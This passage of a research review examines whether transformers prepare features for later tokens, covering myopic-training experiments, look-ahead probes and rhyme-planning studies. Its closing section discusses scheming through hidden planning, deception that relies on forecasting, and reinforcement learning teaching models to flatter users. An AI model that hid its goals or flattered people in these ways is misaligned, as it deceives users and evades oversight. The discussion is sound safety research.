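| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct influence is clearly positive for useful squares (those that affect legal moves) and indistinguishable from zero for useless ones, as the explanation predicts. The combined influence on the useless squares is about half as large, judging by the midpoints of the intervals. Most of it comes from circuit sharing, which has a midpoint of 6.4, compared with 1.8 for pre-caching. For the useful squares, the interval for pre-caching includes zero.

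On these numbers, pre-caching looks like a minor contributor. Yet when Rofin and colleagues trained the Othello model myopically, probes recovered much less of the board. Several factors could reconcile these results. Myopic descent blocks later-token gradients at all positions, including the many that count as shared for any one hidden state. It also blocks the signal for intermediate features that the model needs to work out the board. Finally, the myopic run was unstable and never reached the ordinary model's accuracy, so part of the damage may not be specific to the board.

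The influences vary considerably with the position in the game. Direct influence seems to decline relative to pre-caching as the game goes on, which is odd because later moves have fewer moves after them to prepare for. Rofin and his co-authors call these results noisy and ask for more experiments. They trained the Othello model with only one random seed, so the confidence intervals can't reflect variation between training runs.

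### Syntax and place in the story

To test this on language, Rofin and colleagues traced 21 features in the small TinyStories models, which had a loss 0.76 nats higher under myopic training. Ten features were common parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and ten were common grammatical roles, such as subject or object. The last was the token's position in the original story, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. The models receive a random 64-token excerpt without its starting point, so they have to infer this position from the content.

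Probes for nearly all the features scored about as well on the myopic models as on the ordinary ones. In the ordinary models, direct influence on the parts of speech and grammatical roles was larger than pre-cached influence at all four layers. The breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts this, because knowing whether the current word is a noun or a verb helps a lot in predicting the next word.

The story-place feature behaved differently. Direct influence was larger at the first layer, and pre-cached influence was larger at the second and third. Direct influence was also larger at the fourth, but the difference was barely statistically significant. Pre-caching began to affect the feature only partway through training, which may be when a circuit that uses it formed. Knowing the place in the story probably does little to help predict most next words, but it could help predict many later ones, such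 as those that wrap up a plot.

Rofin and his co-authors suggest that pre-caching supports properties of the text more complex than syntax. In children's stories, these might include which characters are present and what each has done. The study didn't test such properties, but the same method could trace them.

### Delayed and immediate effects in Gemma 2

Training a large language model twice is too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues studied only the finished version of Google's 2024 model Gemma 2 2B. They took their features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 16,384 features for the hidden states at layer 15.

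For each feature, they took texts on which it is especially active and set it to zero at the token where it was strongest. They then compared the model's predictions with and without the change, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If dᵢ₊₁ is the change in the prediction of the very next token, and dⱼ the change for a token further on, the ratio is

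Q(w) = Σ dⱼ / dᵢ₊₁, with the sum over tokens j > i + 1

A feature that changes the immediate prediction by 0.02 and later predictions by 0.06 in total has a ratio of 3. The researchers looked ten tokens ahead, averaged the ratio over several texts and dropped features with almost no effect, which left 14,565 features.

Most ratios were moderate, but the extremes were enormous:

| What the feature responds to | Ratio of delayed to immediate effect |
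|---|---|
| Class and method definitions in code | 13,711 |
| Software licences and permissions | 1,854 |
| Colons and other punctuation | 757 |
| Poverty and marginalised communities | 0.66 |
| The article "An" | 0.011 |
| HTML or CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets | 0.002 |

Features related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure were more common among both the highest and the lowest ratios. The natural logarithm of their ratios had a standard deviation of 1.63, compared with 1.23 for all other features. A ratio one standard deviation above the centre is about 5.1 times the central value for these features and 3.4 times for the rest. Rofin and colleagues link the high ratios to tasks that resemble formal computation, such as parsing a program.

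Some of the high ratios of later to immediate effects may come from tiny denominators. In code, the next token is often nearly certain, so removing a feature may hardly change the immediate prediction. If the later effects add up to 0.1, the ratio is 1 when the immediate effect is 0.1, but 1,000 when it is 0.0001. Averaging over texts makes this worse, because a single text with a tiny denominator can dominate the average. Comparing features on tokens that are equally hard to predict would show how much of the pattern remains.

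In a further test, Rofin and his co-authors added features to the hidden states while the model generated text. Adding features with high ratios led to more code and punctuation, while adding features with low ratios had no clear effect of this kind. The test supports the labels that other language models gave the high-ratio features. It provides little evidence about how the features arose, because adding a feature that responds to code should produce more code regardless of which losses trained it.

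### What the ratio can say about origins

The ratio approximates pre-cached influence divided by direct influence. The approximation treats the model without the feature as if it were still in training, where the losses would push the model to relearn the feature. If removing the feature raises later losses more than it raises the immediate loss, most of that push comes from later tokens.

The derivation assumes that the finished model predicts the data perfectly, so that the KL divergence equals the expected rise in loss. It also uses a linear approximation for the change in loss, even though setting a strongly active feature to zero is a large change. If the losses curve in the same simple way, the error scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor and cancels, but they may not curve that way.

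The larger limitation is that the ratio describes only the neighbourhood of the finished model. A feature that the model first learned for the next token may have acquired many later uses since, and would now look pre-cached. The ratio also leaves out circuit sharing entirely, although that was the largest component for the useless squares in Othello. So a high ratio shows that later predictions depend on a feature more than the immediate one does, which is some evidence for pre-caching but not a history of the feature. (Rofin and colleagues also compared the ratios with each feature's contribution to look-ahead, and found a negative correlation.)

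Later work shows how much a feature's present use can differ from the reason it was learned. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers on artificial processes with unobserved conditions, much like those in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They isolated the part of the observer's estimate of these conditions that matters only for tokens after the next one. They then trained the models further on a reward that also didn't depend on this part.

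The models mostly kept it. After 5,000 steps, a linear probe recovered it between 57 and 100 percent as well as before, depending on the training method. To erase it, Li and colleagues had to add strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, for 50,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning under that pressure left about 1 percent or less. When a penalty kept the model close to its original predictions, 64 percent survived even then. (The long runs used one seed each.)

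In these processes, the information is irrelevant to the next token at every position, so circuit sharing can't easily explain why the pretrained models represent it. Either later losses trained the models to keep it, or it is a by-product of how they combine their inputs. Training the same models myopically from the start, with the gradient from later losses to earlier positions blocked, would help distinguish these explanations.

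The myopic Pythia runs started from ordinary models, so this persistence also makes it more likely that they kept some features that later losses had created and therefore understated the gap.

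## Whether work done for later tokens explains looking ahead

A probe can often predict tokens beyond the next one from a model's current hidden state, which researchers call look-ahead. Other researchers had shown this by 2023, and Wu and colleagues proposed pre-caching as one possible explanation. If later losses train earlier positions to store useful features, the probe may be picking up those features.

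### From prediction to preparation

If a probe can predict the token three places ahead from a hidden state, that state contains information about the token. People want to infer that the model must have stored this information for later, because its present task is only to predict the next token.

The second step fails because information about the next token is often also information about the tokens after it. Suppose a model correctly gives "United" a probability of 0.8, and "States" follows "United" 70 percent of the time. A probe that reads only the forecast of "United" can predict "States" for the token after it and be right at least 56 percent of the time, although the model has done no work for that token. The subject and language of a text have the same effect over longer distances. A hidden state that represents the text as a French recipe helps predict both the next word and the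 fiftieth.

Hanna and Ameisen give the starker example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. At any point, a probe could predict the output five places ahead, but the task requires no planning.

The breadcrumbs and pre-caching hypotheses both predict look-ahead. A direct way to distinguish them would be to fit the same probes to an ordinary model and a myopic one. If look-ahead were equally good in both models, later losses would not be needed to explain it. Neither Wu's group nor Rofin's reports this comparison for ordinary text.

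### The look-ahead test in Gemma 2

Rofin and colleagues tested the link in a finished model instead. They took the Gemma 2 2B features whose ratios of delayed to immediate effect they had already estimated, and measured how much each one contributes to look-ahead:

1. For each distance, up to five tokens, they trained a linear map on text from the Pile. The map turns the present hidden state into a vector from which Gemma's own output layer, kept frozen, predicts the more distant token.
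2. They used a singular value decomposition to rank the directions in the hidden state by how strongly the map responds to them, and kept the top r.
3. They projected each feature's direction onto the space that those r directions span, and took the cosine between the feature and its projection.

The cosine is 1 if the feature lies entirely within the part of the hidden state that the map relies on most, and 0 if it lies entirely outside it. For example, if a hidden state had three entries and the map mainly used the first two, a feature with direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) would have a cosine of 0.6.

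If pre-caching explained look-ahead, features with a high ratio of delayed to immediate effect should have had high cosines. Instead, the two were negatively correlated for every map. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. They think look-ahead arises because predictions at different positions need similar features, and that implicit planning contributes little.

One weakness of the test is that a linear map can miss information that is useful only in combination with other information. In the Conditioned Majority task, the model marks each position that follows an "A". The mark alone gives almost no information about which token will fill the second half. It has to be combined with the token at the marked position, and a linear map can't do that. The clearest example of pre-caching in the same paper could therefore score close to zero on this measure of look-ahead.

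The maps also reach only five tokens ahead, and the ratio uses a window of ten, so neither measure detects a feature that becomes useful two hundred tokens later.

The relationship may also be weak. The paper shows the correlations as curves, and with more than 14,000 features, even a correlation of −0.02 would be distinguishable from zero, so a negative sign alone isn't much evidence. Part of the correlation may also come from how the two measures work. A feature that directly promotes a particular word has a large immediate effect, which lowers its ratio, and a linear map can easily use it. A feature that marks the structure of a program may have a high ratio but be little help in predicting the next token.

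The result better supports the more modest claim in that section's heading, that pre-caching and look-ahead are separate phenomena. Look-ahead can arise without pre-caching, and a model can pre-cache information for later tokens in a form that no linear probe can decode as a prediction. A weak link between the two is therefore evidence against using look-ahead as a sign of pre-caching, but it doesn't show that pre-caching is rare. The result also comes from one layer of one model with 2 billion parameters.

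### Changing a planned rhyme

Interventions give stronger evidence of planning than probes do, because they show whether a representation affects what the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning requires a representation to cause a particular later word (forward planning) and to shape the words leading up to it (backward planning).

When a model reads "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That is forward planning. But the model would have written "is" anyway, so there is no backward planning. Pre-caching has nearly the opposite requirement, because it concerns features that don't help the present prediction. A representation that meets the definition of a plan must help predict some word before the planned one, so the "Austin" representation could be pre-caching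 without being a plan.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers looked for both effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They approximated its computation with interpretable features and traced how these influenced one another. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like".

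When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70 percent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that this evidence rests on a few examples from one closed model. They used a simpler method to test 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from the sound of "sick" to the sound of "pain", they averaged the hidden states at the ends of many lines with each sound and subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average. They then added 1.5 times this difference at a single token at the end of a new first line. After this change, the models usually rhymed with the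 new sound about as often as they had rhymed with the old one before, except for models that rhymed poorly to begin with.

To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model write that word again. The model might see only "And stood for years, enduring every", for example. With nothing to indicate that a rhyme is due, the model can produce a word with the right sound more often than chance only if the rest of the line leads towards it. All the models did produce such words more often than chance. Lines written under steering led towards the new rhyme about as well as unsteered lines led towards the old one.

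The same method worked on questions. At the end of a question, steering the models from an answer such as "eye" to one such as "heart" shifted the article from "an" to "a" in all 23 models.

Some of the steering results have a simpler explanation than planning. Steering on the last word of the line typically worked best in lower layers, where the hidden state still mostly reflects the word itself. Adding the vector there may be much like replacing the word. Even a model that never planned would then produce the new rhyme, by attending to the altered word at the end of the second line. Steering at the line break is harder to explain this way because a line break has no sound, but steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

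Hanna and Ameisen found less backward planning in the Qwen-3 models. When they steered the larger ones towards a new rhyme, the models produced it about 40 percent of the time. But the models were no more likely to produce it after a second line written under steering than after the original second line. This doesn't necessarily contradict Maar's results on Qwen-3, because the tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model produced the last word, so it could reach the new rhyme after almost any beginning of the line. Maar and his co-authors removed the first line and the steering, so only the earlier words of the second line could indicate the rhyme. Their test should therefore detect weaker backward planning than Hanna and Ameisen's.

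### Does a planned rhyme help with the very next word?

The more a planned rhyme helps predict the next word, the more likely it is to be an example of breadcrumbs rather than pre-caching. How much it helps differs between the position that stores the plan and the positions that use it.

When a model uses the plan, it can strongly affect the next word. Maar and colleagues studied a couplet in which the first line ends in "brick" and the second begins "And stood for years, enduring". Without steering, Gemma 2 9B preferred "every" (as in "every trick") to "sun" by odds of about 13 to 1. Steering towards the sound of "rain" changed the odds to about 240 to 1 in favour of "sun" (as in "sun and rain"). Having the rhyme available at that position clearly helps a model reduce its loss on the next token.

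The model stores the rhyme at the end of the first line, where it predicts the first word of the second line. The evidence points to a much smaller benefit at that position. Two attention heads carry most of the rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B. In four couplets, giving only these heads the activations they have under steering reproduced 59 to 93 percent of steering's effect. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they significantly affect predictions only at certain positions, usually late in the line.

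Hanna and Ameisen describe a similar circuit in Qwen-3. The model begins the second line with little planning. Later, features that signal that the line is about to end make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve information about the rhyme.

In the carrot couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku began the line with "His hunger was" whether it ended in "rabbit" or "habit". In some other poems, the plan did affect the first word. For example, injecting "green" changed it from "Illuminating" to "Upon". But injecting a word unrelated to the poem is a much larger change than switching between two natural rhymes, so this example is weak evidence of how useful an ordinary plan is at the start of a line.

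A rhyme stored at the line break is therefore a better candidate for pre-caching than the forecast of a noun that decides between "a" and "an", but it isn't a confirmed case. The next-token loss near the end of a line trains a circuit that works out rhymes, and because all positions share the same weights, that circuit may also run at the line break. The model might not need the stored rhyme at later positions either, since it can look up the last word of the first line and work out what rhymes with it. One could train a myopic model on verse and check whether features for words like "rabbit" still appear at the line break.

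### How far ahead models look on other tasks

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (*Internal Planning in Language Models*, 2025) found that the horizon depends strongly on the task. They trained small transformers and compressed the models' hidden states into a limited set of codes. They then measured how much knowing the code for the whole prompt reduces uncertainty about the code for the final hidden state at each generated token, a quantity called mutual information.

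This information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens on sentences from an artificial grammar, but stayed high on a path-finding task. Each prompt in that task listed a graph's connections in random order, and the model had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. For paths of four nodes, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as if the model worked backwards from the goal.

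This task comes closer to isolating pre-caching than the rhymes do. The answer always starts with node 1, so the next token is certain at the end of the prompt, and information at that position about the intermediate nodes can't improve the prediction. But mutual information doesn't show that the model has worked out the path, because the list of connections already determines which paths are correct.

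A second measurement partly deals with this problem. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy. When the model answered correctly, the prompt's code contained 7.6 times as much information about the correct path the model did not choose as about the decoy. For paths of six nodes, the ratio was only 1.45. So the hidden states seem to distinguish paths that reach the goal before the model writes any of them, though much less clearly on the harder task. Later losses could have trained the hidden states to do this, or the model could have learned to do it at the answer positions and applied it to the prompt through the shared weights.

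Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained models to predict several future tokens at every position, which rewards look-ahead directly. Accuracy on the longer paths rose from 60 to 85 percent, but the horizon changed little. Across all the tasks, they found no consistent difference from ordinary training, possibly because ordinary training already rewards much of this preparation through the later-token gradient.

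When a model can write out its reasoning, it seems to plan precisely only a short way ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the hidden states at points in a written chain of reasoning to predict the rest of it. On tasks made up of many small steps, the probes could identify the final answer only near the end, once the model had done the relevant step. They also predicted tokens less accurately the further ahead those tokens were, and couldn't reliably predict how long the reasoning would be.

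On questions that depend more on knowledge, early hidden states did give a rough indication of the answer. But this indication was less accurate than the model's answers without written reasoning, so Xu and colleagues attribute it to pattern matching rather than a precise plan. They could still use it to skip written reasoning on 16 percent of the questions in one commonsense test and 12 percent in a general-knowledge test, with overall accuracy falling by only 0.03.

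The same models may still be able to prepare further ahead than these short horizons suggest. If a model is about to write down an intermediate result, computing it earlier has little benefit, because later positions can read it from the text. In the experiments with filler tokens, where models could not write down their reasoning, intermediate results appeared in hidden states well before the answer.

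Looking ahead also depends on model size. Of the Qwen-3 models whose internal features Hanna and Ameisen studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an" when the upcoming noun required it. Some smaller models computed that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, so they may look further ahead.

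### Would myopic training make models safer?

Planning in hidden states concerns AI safety researchers because a model could pursue a secret goal without revealing it in the text it writes, a risk known as scheming. Hanna and Ameisen mention this risk, although they observed little complex planning in Qwen-3. Myopic training might reduce the risk by removing one incentive for hidden preparation.

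Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models may be safer or easier to interpret. If everything a model computes at a position directly serves the next token, an investigator has only one prediction to explain at each position. They also point to their multiplication experiment, in which the myopic model could not use padding zeros. A model that can't prepare as much in its hidden states might have to write down more of its reasoning, where people can monitor it. Nobody has shown that this happens in a large model.

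The interpretability argument is weaker than it looks because myopic training doesn't remove circuit sharing. An investigator who assumes that all of the model's computation serves the next token would sometimes look for a purpose that isn't there.

In the sine task, the ordinary model, which stored its sines in advance, was easier to understand than the myopic one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the myopic model also failed the task. But it shows that preparing a result in advance can make a computation simpler, and forcing a model to compute each result only when it is needed may make the model harder to understand.

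Blocking the gradient makes models perform worse. The gap was modest in GPT-2 but appeared to grow with model size, and the models that raise the most serious safety concerns are much larger than any that researchers have trained this way. Developers would probably need more parameters or more training to close the gap, so they have a reason to avoid the method unless its safety benefits are clear.

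A more basic problem is that myopic training leaves the most worrying kind of planning in place. To deceive someone, a model has to choose its present words based on what it expects to happen later. The present loss alone can train this forecasting, as it can for the choice between "a" and "an". For example, to predict the next sentence of a character who is lying, a model has to work out what the lie is meant to achieve. Backward planning can survive myopic training for the same reason. Myopic training mainly discourages a model from storing information that has no present use, and it isn't clear that such storage matters more for safety than the planning that remains.

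Reinforcement learning raises a further difficulty. In its simplest form, a model writes an answer, receives a reward R for the whole of it, and adjusts the probability of each token it wrote in the direction

R · ∇ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ)

Stop-gradients in the attention layers would prevent this term from changing the computation at earlier positions. But R depends on the whole answer, including the tokens after xₜ₊₁. If users reward a model for leaving them pleased at the end of a conversation, it can learn to flatter them in its first sentence, even with every gradient between positions blocked.

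Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that learning from its own outputs may put more pressure on a model to plan. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives the correct "an" from the training text. When it learns from its own outputs, it has to continue from its mistake. A developer who wanted to prevent planning would therefore need to restrict the reward as well as the gradients in attention, for example by rewarding each step without regard to later ones.

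Myopic training may be more useful as a research tool. Researchers could train two small models on the same data, one ordinary and one myopic, and look for features that appear only in the ordinary one. Those features would be good candidates for hidden preparation for later tokens. They are also the features researchers are most likely to miss if they study only effects on the next token.
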